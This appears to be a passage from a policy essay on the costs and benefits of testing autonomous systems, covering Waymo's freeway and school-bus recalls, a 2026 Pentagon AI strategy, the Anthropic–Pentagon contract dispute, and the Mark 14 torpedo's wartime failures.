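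Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June. By November its cars were entering closed lanes again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall before it had a repair ready, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

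| Fault and date of recall | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, December 2025 | Software update in November, with service continuing | More violations, and a federal query a year later |
| Driving into floods on faster roads, May 2026 | Restrictions the same day | Permanent repair still in development when Waymo filed |
| Entering freeway construction zones, July 2026 | Restrictions in April | Seven more entries in May, a software update in June, and further entries by November |
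| Driving in closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Freeway service stopped nationwide | Repair unfinished on 20 November |

The first repairs may have been too narrow. After Phoenix, Waymo worked on its cars' awareness of freeway closures, but the cars in the Bay Area had to interpret a line of cones. Waymo then improved the software's recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority, yet cars later entered closed lanes in what Waymo called unusual circumstances. A retest on new road layouts, chosen by someone who hadn't designed the repair, might have shown sooner that the repairs were too narrow.

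The spring failures also came in clusters. Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, presumably because cars with the same software met the same signs or cones. The four quiet weeks between those days were therefore much weaker evidence of safety than the mileage suggested. The rule of three treats each mile as a separate trial, but this fault was tested only when a car met a new layout of cones or signs, which happened far less often.

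Cones and closure signs are ordinary features of a freeway, so Waymo should have tested its cars thoroughly around them before carrying passengers there. Its good record on city streets couldn't replace those tests. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that ordinary tests could catch many failures, though it doesn't mean ordinary conditions are especially risky, since cars spend most of their time in them.

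A collision that led to another recall in November is the best candidate for a failure that no reasonable test would have found. A police officer was directing traffic by hand when something briefly hid him from a Waymo that had been following his directions. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source than the filings, dates the crash to 8 May and reports that the car had stopped as instructed, then moved forward once it could no longer see him.

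Few testers would have thought of that exact scene. But if this account is right, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software lost track of where the woman had been. Testers can look for such faults by briefly hiding whatever the car is responding to in every test they already run. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about six months after the date AutoSpies gives for the crash.

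### Lost permits, closed companies and public trust

The financial costs of these failures vary much more than the injuries do. Uber lost nine months of road testing and closed its operation in Tempe, where it had employed 254 vehicle operators. Cruise lost its permit and then closed, though losing the permit was probably not the only reason. Waymo is not operating on freeways for now but still runs on city streets.

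California's freeway ban is a better model than a complete suspension when a fault is confined to one kind of road. It removes the danger and still allows the trips for which there is good evidence of safety. A complete suspension was easier to justify for Cruise, because a car might hit someone on any street and would need to respond properly afterwards.

Some of the burden falls on people outside the company. Atlanta's schools told bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop. Austin's school district was in effect doing some of Waymo's monitoring, though it hadn't volunteered. Its staff documented violations from bus cameras, reported them to the police and looked into legal action.

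Lost trust is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they trusted riding in an automated vehicle. They argue that incidents such as the Cruise dragging have eroded trust, which seems likely, but one survey can't show how much of the distrust came from those incidents. Many people might be wary of a driverless car even if none had ever crashed.

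Distrust can also spread from one company to another. Testimony filed with Oregon's legislature, for instance, included Ekbatani's article about the buses in Austin. A company that fields a car too early therefore shares the resulting loss of trust with more careful competitors, which gives each company less reason to test than would be best for the industry as a whole.

Independent testing would let people distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Liu and colleagues point out that no systematic programme of this kind exists for driverless cars. Until one does, a legislator who reads about a robotaxi passing a school bus has little basis for deciding whether another company's cars would do the same.

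## What delay costs for autonomous weapons

An army can also lose lives by waiting. Suppose enemy drones kill 20 of its soldiers a month, and an automatic gun that shoots down drones would prevent half of those deaths if it always worked. The army would then appear to lose 30 lives by testing the gun for three months, far more than a city would lose if a robotaxi company spent three months on a repair.

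The case for fielding the gun early holds only if four things are true. Enemy drones must be killing soldiers now or be about to, the gun must work well enough to stop the drones, testing must be what keeps the gun from the troops, and the gun must save more people than it kills by mistake.

### How long the war lasts

Suppose the untested gun works only half the time, so it saves five soldiers a month instead of ten. Three months of testing and repair would make it work 90% of the time. Alternatively, the army could field the gun at once and have engineers fix faults as soldiers find them, which would take six months.

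| Soldiers saved if the war lasts | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now, never repair | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Field now, finish repairs after six months | 15 | 30 | 84 |
| Test and repair for three months, then field | 0 | 27 | 81 |

With these invented figures, the tested gun arrives too late to save anybody in a three-month war. In a year-long war, testing saves 21 more soldiers than fielding a faulty gun and never repairing it, but three fewer than fielding it and repairing it in service. Early fielding saves more lives over the year if engineers can find and fix the faults in combat within about seven months.

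The table does not count people the gun kills by mistake. If the faulty gun killed one friendly pilot or civilian a month and the repaired gun killed none, fielding the gun early would save a net 78 lives over the year, and testing first would save 81.

In peacetime, a delay for testing leads to deaths only if a war starts before the tests end. If the chance of that is 5%, a three-month delay leads to fewer than one death on average. A government may still want to hurry because it hopes a new weapon will deter an attack, but the weapon can do that only if the enemy believes it works.

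### The January 2026 strategy

The American government has adopted a general version of the argument for speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what its designers or users intend.

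He gives no estimate of either risk. The strategy covers office chatbots as well as weapons, and his claim is much easier to accept for a chatbot that drafts memos than for a gun that chooses its own targets. The table above shows that even among weapons, the answer can change with the length of the war or the speed of repairs, so applying a rule that speed always matters more would mean deciding each case without examining the weapon.

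Hegseth also orders officials to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that lists testing and certification alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing itself among the obstacles. He may instead want to remove whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of test ranges, which would be hard to object to.

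A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive only requirements that don't come from a statute, so it can't waive the law that requires operational testing before a major weapon programme enters full production. But a small purchase of cheap drones may not count as a major programme, in which case that law wouldn't apply. The board might also be able to waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather than law, although Hegseth doesn't mention the directive.

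Hegseth explained his reasoning in a speech at SpaceX a few days later, saying the department now treated barriers in areas including testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The idea is that a slow purchase endangers soldiers by leaving them without something they need, whereas a hasty one may only waste money.

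This is a good argument for buying 50 prototypes that might not work. It is a much weaker argument for sending an untested weapon to the front, where a malfunction could harm the soldiers it was meant to help.

Abou-Elias and Hartung object in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology instead of by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact" and wants them to guide future spending. But deployment speed will probably get more attention, because officials can report it every month, while nobody may learn how well a weapon performs until there is a war.

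The strategy also calls for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. If a weapon used one of these models, its testers would have less than a month to find out how the new version differed from the old one.

Hegseth raised the issue again on 30 September, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is meant to deal with an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

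### Umm Qasr and the drones over Ukraine

There is some evidence that unmanned machines save time or lives in war. In 2003 American forces used small underwater vehicles to help clear the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr of mines. Captain Michael Tillotson, who commanded the naval task force, estimated that without them the clearance would have taken two and a half times as long, or another 20 days (quoted in Ervin, Madden and Pollitt, 2014, *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Independent Test and Evaluation*).

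The commander's figures imply that the clearance took about 13 days with the vehicles and would have taken 33 without them. This is one person's judgement, and nobody tested it by clearing part of the port without vehicles. Still, a machine that searches the seabed with sonar is plausibly faster than divers alone, and a faster clearance means people spend less time in the minefield.

However, Umm Qasr is weak support for skipping tests, because the Navy's independent test force had already evaluated an earlier version of the vehicles in the late 1990s. The vehicles also only looked for mines, so mistaking a rock for a mine would waste an hour of a diver's time, whereas an autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank kills the driver.

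In Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times. The figure shows how dangerous it would be to face an enemy's drones without an effective defence. But it includes drones that people fly by remote control, so we can't infer from it how many more lives a drone would save if it chose its own targets, or how much testing that drone would need.

An untested weapon might also save civilians. Donald Trump wrote in his June memorandum on AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. People make terrible mistakes with existing weapons, so a machine that made fewer would be worth having soon. That is a reason to compare the machine's error rate with the human one, and the army has to measure both to do so.

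### When the weapon doesn't deliver

An unreliable weapon may save far fewer people than its developer promised. Ervin and colleagues, who had tested the Navy's underwater vehicles for years, wrote that "fleet operators will not use an unreliable system", even if it offers a new capability. If they are right, the faulty gun in the example wouldn't save five soldiers a month for long. After it jammed a few times, the soldiers would go back to what they used before, and they might not trust the repaired version.

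Soldiers could also be worse off with the gun than without it. A unit that believes it is protected may drive in daylight or leave its older weapons behind. If these risks meant that enemy drones would kill 30 soldiers a month instead of 20 before counting the gun's protection, a gun that stopped half of the attacks would reduce deaths to 15, only five fewer than with no gun and no extra risk. A gun that stopped a quarter of the attacks would leave more than 22 deaths a month, which is worse than the original 20.

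Enemies also look for weaknesses. Abou-Elias and Hartung say that the Viet Cong used fairly simple countermeasures to defeat the "electronic battlefield" that American generals expected to transform the war in Vietnam. They also cite a government analysis of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that the evidence didn't support the claim of one bomb per target for laser-guided weapons. On average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed.

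Guided bombs may still have been much better than unguided ones, but those figures show that developers can be wrong about the size of the benefit, which an argument about delay depends on. If the gun's true benefit is a fifth of the claimed benefit, the loss from waiting for it is also a fifth of what was claimed.

Tests give an army a better estimate of a weapon's benefit, but they leave a lot of doubt about how often it will make wrongful attacks. After 30 realistic missions without one, an army that used the weapon on 100 missions a month still couldn't rule out ten wrongful attacks a month. Another 30 clean missions would lower that limit to about five. If the weapon saves ten soldiers a month, those extra missions could matter a great deal in deciding whether to field it.

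Some commanders want this kind of assurance themselves. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must first have confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

Soldiers get no protection from a weapon that is still in storage. If an army is losing 20 soldiers a month, even a mediocre autonomous gun may be worth fielding right away if it can only shoot at objects in the sky above an empty plain. The case for early use is strongest when a failure would leave soldiers about as safe as they were without the weapon.

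### Does testing cause the delay?

People often blame testing for both the time a test takes and the time spent repairing the faults it reveals. Suppose a gun fails a three-week test and engineers then spend five months fixing it. Without the test, soldiers would have received the gun almost six months sooner, but with the fault unrepaired.

The Army had already been using the Gray Eagle drone for three years by the time of its initial operational test, which lasted less than three weeks. The Navy spent more than two decades on its Remote Minehunting System before cancelling it, mainly because the vehicle kept breaking down. The weeks spent on testing did not keep a working machine from people who needed it in either case.

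The Navy also bought an underwater minehunter quickly, without giving up independent tests. In December 2011 the Office of the Secretary of Defense approved an accelerated programme to send the Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish to the Fifth Fleet. The first vehicles arrived seven months later. Navy operators had already evaluated the Kingfish in early 2011, and its design drew on years of experience with smaller versions.

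The Navy then improved it in stages, demonstrating new sensors and control technology with the fleet in November 2013, putting them through operational tests in February and April 2014, and only then releasing them for regular use. In the meantime, civilian contractors led by a government employee operated the vehicles. Ervin and colleagues call this staged approach "build a little, test a little, field a little".

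For 12 years, the independent test team on this family of vehicles had one to three people working part time, and it is hard to argue that a team that small delayed the fleet. The testers came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Ervin and colleagues were writing in the laboratory's journal, so they had some reason to praise the arrangement.

If nobody could write down how to measure a requirement, the testers wanted it rewritten until somebody could. They also found that early sonars made some ordinary objects look like mines. So when they measured how often the vehicle mistook harmless objects for mines, they used objects that didn't look like mines on sonar, to avoid an ambiguous result.

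The planners also avoided delay by not requiring the vehicle to handle every kind of mine. It had to reach a threshold against some threats, and the testers recorded how it did against harder ones. The fleet got a vehicle that worked in known conditions, along with a description of the conditions in which it might fail.

A few programmes can't show how often testing delays weapons. The number of test days also understates the wait, because testers may need months to write a plan, find a range and install instruments. Where this preparation causes the delay, the army can hire more testers or build more ranges. Trump's memorandum asks for plans for a national-security AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Cutting the Pentagon's test office could make the wait longer.

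### When the enemy changes every month

Rapid change at the front is a better argument against slow testing. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and weapons that identify tanks by shape stop recognising them until somebody updates the software. McKee and Colclough say that armies may need such updates within hours, and that Ukraine and Russia are already constantly innovating and responding to each other's innovations.

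Suppose a weapon recognises 80% of enemy tanks, the enemy changes its disguise every 30 days, and each new disguise cuts the rate to 20%. If the army takes 20 days to restore the rate, the weapon recognises 40% of tanks on average. If it takes two days, the average is 76%. A three-week approval process would therefore reduce the average recognition rate by about half compared with a two-day one.

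But suppose that one update in ten doesn't work, and that nobody notices until the next disguise appears. Without testing, the average falls from 76% to about 70%. With a one-day test that catches every bad update, followed when necessary by two more days of repair and another test, the average is about 73%. So the test makes the weapon more effective, even though it delays every update.

If each test took longer than about two and a half days, the weapon would be less effective on average than without testing. This supports Hegseth's complaint about slow processes, but it is a reason to make tests fast. Soldiers might also notice a bad update within days, which would make the test less valuable.

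The calculation so far covers only bad updates that make the weapon miss tanks. An update that helps it recognise tanks under tyres may also make it mistake lorries carrying tyres for tanks. Soldiers are less likely to notice this error than missed tanks, because the weapon is still destroying tanks. Testing every update overnight on a standing set of recordings of civilian vehicles would catch some of these errors without taking days.

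### The legal floor

Some weapons are unlawful no matter how many soldiers they would save. According to McKee and Colclough, lawyers who review a weapon for the US military ask whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Roughly, a weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can both direct it at a military target and limit its effects to that target.

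If the weapon passes, the lawyers also consider whether to restrict its use, and whether to recommend special training or rules of engagement. A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully, for instance if a commander sends one that can't tell soldiers from farmers into a village.

The best-known source of the duty to review weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its own policy of reviewing weapons predates it. Department directives now require a review of every new or modified weapon. The Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive a requirement that exists only in a directive, but it can't waive the ban on indiscriminate weapons, because that ban comes from international law.

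This standard is low. A weapon that attacked the wrong target on one mission in 20 might well not count as inherently indiscriminate, since its operators could still direct it at military targets. A lawful weapon therefore isn't necessarily reliable enough to use. The review also depends on test results, because to judge whether people can direct an autonomous weapon at military targets, a lawyer needs to know what it does when it encounters anything else.

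McKee and Colclough worry about how long legal reviews take. Army lawyers at headquarters conduct them, and if soldiers' changes to a weapon substantially alter its intended use or effects, the old legal opinion no longer applies. One office can't keep up with changes made every few days, which McKee and Colclough call a single point of failure. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum sets a 10-day target for such reviews, which would still be slow compared with the tyre example.

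They suggest that lawyers attached to units could do preliminary reviews, or that headquarters could approve the basic weapon and leave later modifications to lawyers in the theatre of war. They also want the Army to define when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review. This seems sensible if the approval of the basic weapon states what a modified version must still not attack. A lawyer near the front could then approve an update based on the previous night's test, rather than having to rely on the assurances of a commander who badly wants it.

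### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed about who should decide when AI may control a weapon. Anthropic wanted assurances in its contract that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP.

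Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. By the start of October an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, C4ISRNET reported.

One argument for a limit like Anthropic's is that using a model to choose targets before anyone has shown it can do so reliably means fielding an under-tested weapon. The developer may also know more than its customer about how the model fails, and a contract can bind a government that is willing to waive its own rules.

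The Pentagon makes the serious argument that commanders, unlike a company's managers, are accountable through an elected government for how their forces fight. Trump's memorandum keeps responsibility with commanders and the heads of agencies. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. An army whose software was restricted during a battle could lose lives, just as it could if the software failed.

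Some members of Congress share part of this view. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said at a hearing in May that she didn't believe a private company should decide the rules, and that Congress should set limits, Military Times reported.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. But in April the military had revised its targeting doctrine to say that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The statements are compatible, because the first is about the present and the second is about the future, but a supplier signing a multi-year contract would have reason to care about both.

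Neither side's preferred contract would establish whether a model is reliable enough. The January strategy calls for "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, but a use can be lawful long before anyone has shown that it works. A permanent ban would still apply to a model that had passed every test. If reliability is the concern, a better clause would allow the model to control weapons only after independent testers had approved that use. This wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to machines making these decisions at all, but that objection has little to do with tests.

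The government has chosen to pressure suppliers instead. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that people largely see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

### Rewriting Directive 3000.09

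Directive 3000.09, which contains the Pentagon's main rules on testing autonomous weapons, may soon change. At the May hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The administration had asked for $55 billion for the group that develops these weapons, up from $225 million the year before. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating" because of new capabilities, new threats and lessons from fighting Iran.

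In June, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version since.

Trump wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but he also orders "rigorous" measures, including testing, to assure the reliability of AI systems. He defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. He separately requires AI to be robust, which he defines as including performance outside the intended conditions. If Hegseth dropped the directive's testing rules altogether, he would have trouble reconciling that with the memorandum.

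A smaller change to the directive is more likely to matter. A new version might exempt updates that officials consider minor from the retesting rule. That could be reasonable for a correction to a map display, but less so for retraining a weapon to recognise tanks covered with tyres. Annual reviews would help the rules keep up with the technology, but they would also give officials a yearly chance to loosen the rules slightly. NASA's standard for turbine blades declined through small steps of this kind.

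Congress could stop the Barrier Removal Board from waiving testing requirements by putting them into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The new command's timetable shows that many things besides tests can delay weapons. Hegseth wants the command to both buy and use autonomous weapons, and its planners intend to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than for one type of drone.

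A Pentagon memorandum of 30 November calls for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach an initial level of capability by 1 October 2027, a year after it was announced. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Setting up a command of this kind requires legislation. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the money to start it is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees in January, so Hegseth will need their support. The planners say he can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

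Putting buyers and users together should speed up repairs. A soldier who sees a drone fail on Monday could tell the engineer that evening, and in the earlier example a quick repair in service made early fielding worthwhile. But one commander might then choose a weapon, pay for it, judge whether it works and answer for the delay if it doesn't. Congress and the Pentagon moved away from a similar arrangement in 1971. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, so the planners still have to decide who will test the command's weapons and whether that person can refuse the commander.

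## What fielding under-tested weapons has cost

Serious faults in a weapon can survive for years when the same organisation builds it, tests it and judges the complaints about it. This happened with the Mark 14, the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for both the torpedo and the station at Newport that built and tested torpedoes.

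The Mark 14 torpedo couldn't choose its own target, so it was less autonomous than many weapons armies are buying now, but nobody could correct it after launch. It steered itself, kept its own depth, and carried a magnetic exploder designed to go off under a ship's keel without touching the hull.

### How the tests missed the faults

The torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its crew had set it. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Navy's official history of the Bureau, gives several causes. Designers had moved the depth control towards the tail and mounted it at a slight angle, so it didn't respond properly to depth. The Bureau had also increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, which made the nose heavier.

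Newport checked the depth with a recorder inside the torpedo. The recorder and the depth control both relied on water pressure and were both in the wrong place, so they made the same error. If a torpedo set for 10 feet ran at 20, the recorder showed 10. The station sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which gave an independent measurement, and the holes in the nets contradicted the recorder. But the station believed the recorder because nets hang unevenly in a current.

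A company can make the same mistake with a driverless car if it uses the car's own software to label its test recordings. Pedestrians the software can't detect won't be labeled, so the test won't count them as missed.

The torpedoes Newport tested also differed from the ones submarines fired in war. For a test, the station replaced the warhead with a liquid-filled head that emptied at the end of the run, so that the torpedo floated and could be reused. This head had once closely matched the warhead, but the Bureau kept making the warhead heavier. The fleet's own exercises didn't reveal the problem either, because crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it, and nobody measured how far under they went.

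The magnetic exploder had even less testing. Cox (2017) writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. In exercises, an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and the Navy counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship. A torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, and industry couldn't make enough of them. The Naval Undersea Museum adds that the Navy feared using up its small stock.

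The Navy fired two experimental torpedoes with the exploder at an old submarine, and one sank it. One success in two attempts is consistent with almost any success rate between 1% and 99%. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* points out that the Bureau later let a fuze with a 50% success rate go into production for anti-aircraft shells. But a gun crew can fire again within seconds, while a submarine crew may have risked their lives to get into position for one attack.

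The Navy had a clear warning in 1938, when half of a destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned during a practice off California. Many surfaced with mud on their noses in water 90 feet deep, which showed they had hit the bottom. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling. He may have been right about the maintenance, but that didn't rule out a design fault.

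### Twenty-one months of repairs

The failures began almost immediately. On 24 December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing. The torpedoes had worked in the Bureau's tests, so the Bureau blamed submarine captains, and the Navy removed a number of them from command. Cox thinks some of them deserved it, but their torpedoes had certainly made their results worse.

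In the summer of 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken over the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, settled the question of how deep the torpedoes ran by having crews fire them through nets. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with very little success.

Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, many more exploded too early. On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunney fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit but exploded before reaching their targets, lightly damaging one ship. Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder asked permission to switch it off, but the Navy refused until June.

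Switching off the magnetic exploder exposed a fault in the contact exploder, which should have gone off when the torpedo struck a hull. It was most likely to fail when the torpedo hit at a right angle, which was the ideal shot. Crews had to aim for worse angles until engineers could fix it.

| Fault | Why peacetime tests missed it | How the Navy confirmed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about ten feet too deep | The recorder shared the error, and test heads were too light | Firing through nets | Crews corrected the setting from August 1942 |
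| Magnetic exploder went off early | A camera took the place of the sensor | Patrol reports and decoded Japanese messages | Lockwood's submarines switched it off in June 1943 |
| Contact exploder failed on square hits | Practice torpedoes passed under the target | Dropping exploders and firing at cliffs | Repaired in September 1943, according to NavWeaps |

Submarines got these remedies at different times. Lockwood had moved to the Pacific Fleet by 1943, and his old command kept using the magnetic exploder until March 1944, the Naval Submarine League reports.

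Repairs took so long partly because each fault made the next harder to detect. Suppose half of all torpedoes ran at the right depth, half of those didn't explode early, and half of the rest exploded when they struck the hull. Only one shot in eight would work. Correcting the depth would double the success rate, but three shots in four would still fail. Of every 100 torpedoes fired before any repairs, only 25 would reach a hull intact and test the contact exploder. By dropping an exploder onto a steel plate, testers can check it before the other faults are fixed.

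In the anti-drone gun example, fielding the gun early saved more lives over a year only if engineers could repair it in combat within about seven months. The Navy took 21 months to fix the Mark 14's three main faults. This is a reason to doubt promises of quick repairs in service, although the engineering didn't always cause the delay. Once somebody had measured the depth error, crews could correct for it by subtracting ten feet from the setting. The Naval Submarine League argues that a relatively new weapon was bound to have problems, and that the scandal was the refusal to check the complaints quickly.

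The Bureau handled the older Mark 10 torpedo much better. In January 1942, before it had a basic repair, the Bureau told crews that the Mark 10 ran four feet too deep, and they compensated. A fault can do much less harm if crews know about it, even if the repair takes just as long.

When the Navy needed more destroyer torpedoes, it gave the work to a new factory, and the first ones made there had many defects. Cadmium was scarce, so the factory plated the insides with zinc, which corroded and clogged the water strainers. Engines failed, and the Bureau had to recall torpedoes and replate them in the middle of the war. The change of metal made the earlier tests less informative, as a software update does with earlier tests of a driverless car.

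The Mark 14 is weak evidence against fielding weapons quickly in wartime, because the Bureau had plenty of time to test it in peacetime but skipped the tests to save money and torpedoes. At Cox's price, the 800 torpedoes fired before the net tests were worth about $128 million. A dozen live shots at old ships would have used less than $2 million worth. If half of all square hits failed, the chance of all 12 exploding would have been only about 1 in 4,000.

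The Navy was probably right to use the Mark 14 once the war had started. According to *Torpedoes*, the Mark 14 was already producing better results than British or German torpedoes before the Bureau fixed its depth problem. That is the Navy's own assessment, but even an unreliable torpedo let submarines sink some ships they could not have sunk while waiting in port for a better one.

### Missed targets and lost crews

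The Mark 14 torpedo's defects mainly caused Navy missions to fail. Japanese ships that should have sunk kept carrying troops, fuel and aircraft. This presumably led to American deaths later, but nobody can trace a particular death to a particular dud.

The link to American losses is a little clearer for the Mark 13 aerial torpedo. The Navy rarely tested it before the war, but even those few exercises showed that it often went off course, ran too deep or didn't run at all. Pilots therefore had to fly low and slowly when they dropped it, so that it would hit the water more gently, and this made their planes easier to shoot down. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the Japanese shot down nearly every American torpedo bomber, and none of the torpedoes hit.

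Tests after the battle found that restricting crews to low, slow drops had made the torpedo less reliable. The angle at which it entered the water mattered most, and these drops made it land almost flat, which damaged it more. By 1944, after many repairs, crews could drop it from 800 feet at 260 knots.

The Navy had restricted how pilots used a faulty torpedo without finding out why it failed, so the restriction endangered the crews and made the fault worse. No one can say how many of them would have survived with a better torpedo, because their planes were also slow and reached the Japanese carriers before the dive bombers that should have distracted the defenders.

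Some torpedoes also turned in a circle and came back. One probably sank Tullibee, the submarine that had fired it, in March 1944, and another sank Tang the same way that October. Tang's torpedo was a newer type, the Mark 18. The Mark 14 sometimes circled too, and the Navy never completely fixed the problem, although no Mark 14 is known to have sunk its own submarine. It is unclear whether more tests would have saved either crew.

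None of this helps estimate how many civilians an under-tested autonomous weapon might kill. A torpedo that fails to explode harms nobody aboard the target. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can work perfectly mechanically, and its users may record a successful attack. Submariners knew when they had missed, and they complained until somebody listened. The soldiers who launch an autonomous weapon may be miles away from the bus, and the people on it can't report the error as the submariners did.

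Good tests can be slow and dangerous too. Japan spent from the early 1920s until 1935 developing its best torpedo, the Type 93, and had several accidental explosions in the process. It also fired torpedoes at real target ships. The finished torpedo was reliable and had a much longer range than American torpedoes, but testing hadn't removed the danger its compressed oxygen posed to the ships carrying it. Exploding Type 93s fatally damaged the Japanese cruiser Mikuma at Midway.

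### Cutting the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's test office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. By January 2026 it had 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

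Hegseth said the changes would save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. In a speech that November he explained his general approach to buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times (2026)).

He made a similar argument at SpaceX two months later. It has the same weakness, because skipping a test can also increase operational risk. For example, when the Bureau of Ordnance saved money on torpedo tests, it put submarine crews at greater risk.

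The saving is also hard to check. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking for the analysis behind the $300 million figure and complaining that the Pentagon had provided none to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The test office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its work.

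The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office also decided that it no longer needed to watch some programmes. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to nearly six when staffing was lowest, and was almost four after the partial recovery. Some of these posts are administrative, so the average for the people who assess weapons is higher.

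The office rebuilt unevenly. The group for cyber tests went from ten posts to five and back to nine, while the group for land and expeditionary warfare went from 19 to four and then back up only to five. Staff also told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. That lack of expertise matters more now because the Pentagon is trying to field counter-drone jammers faster.

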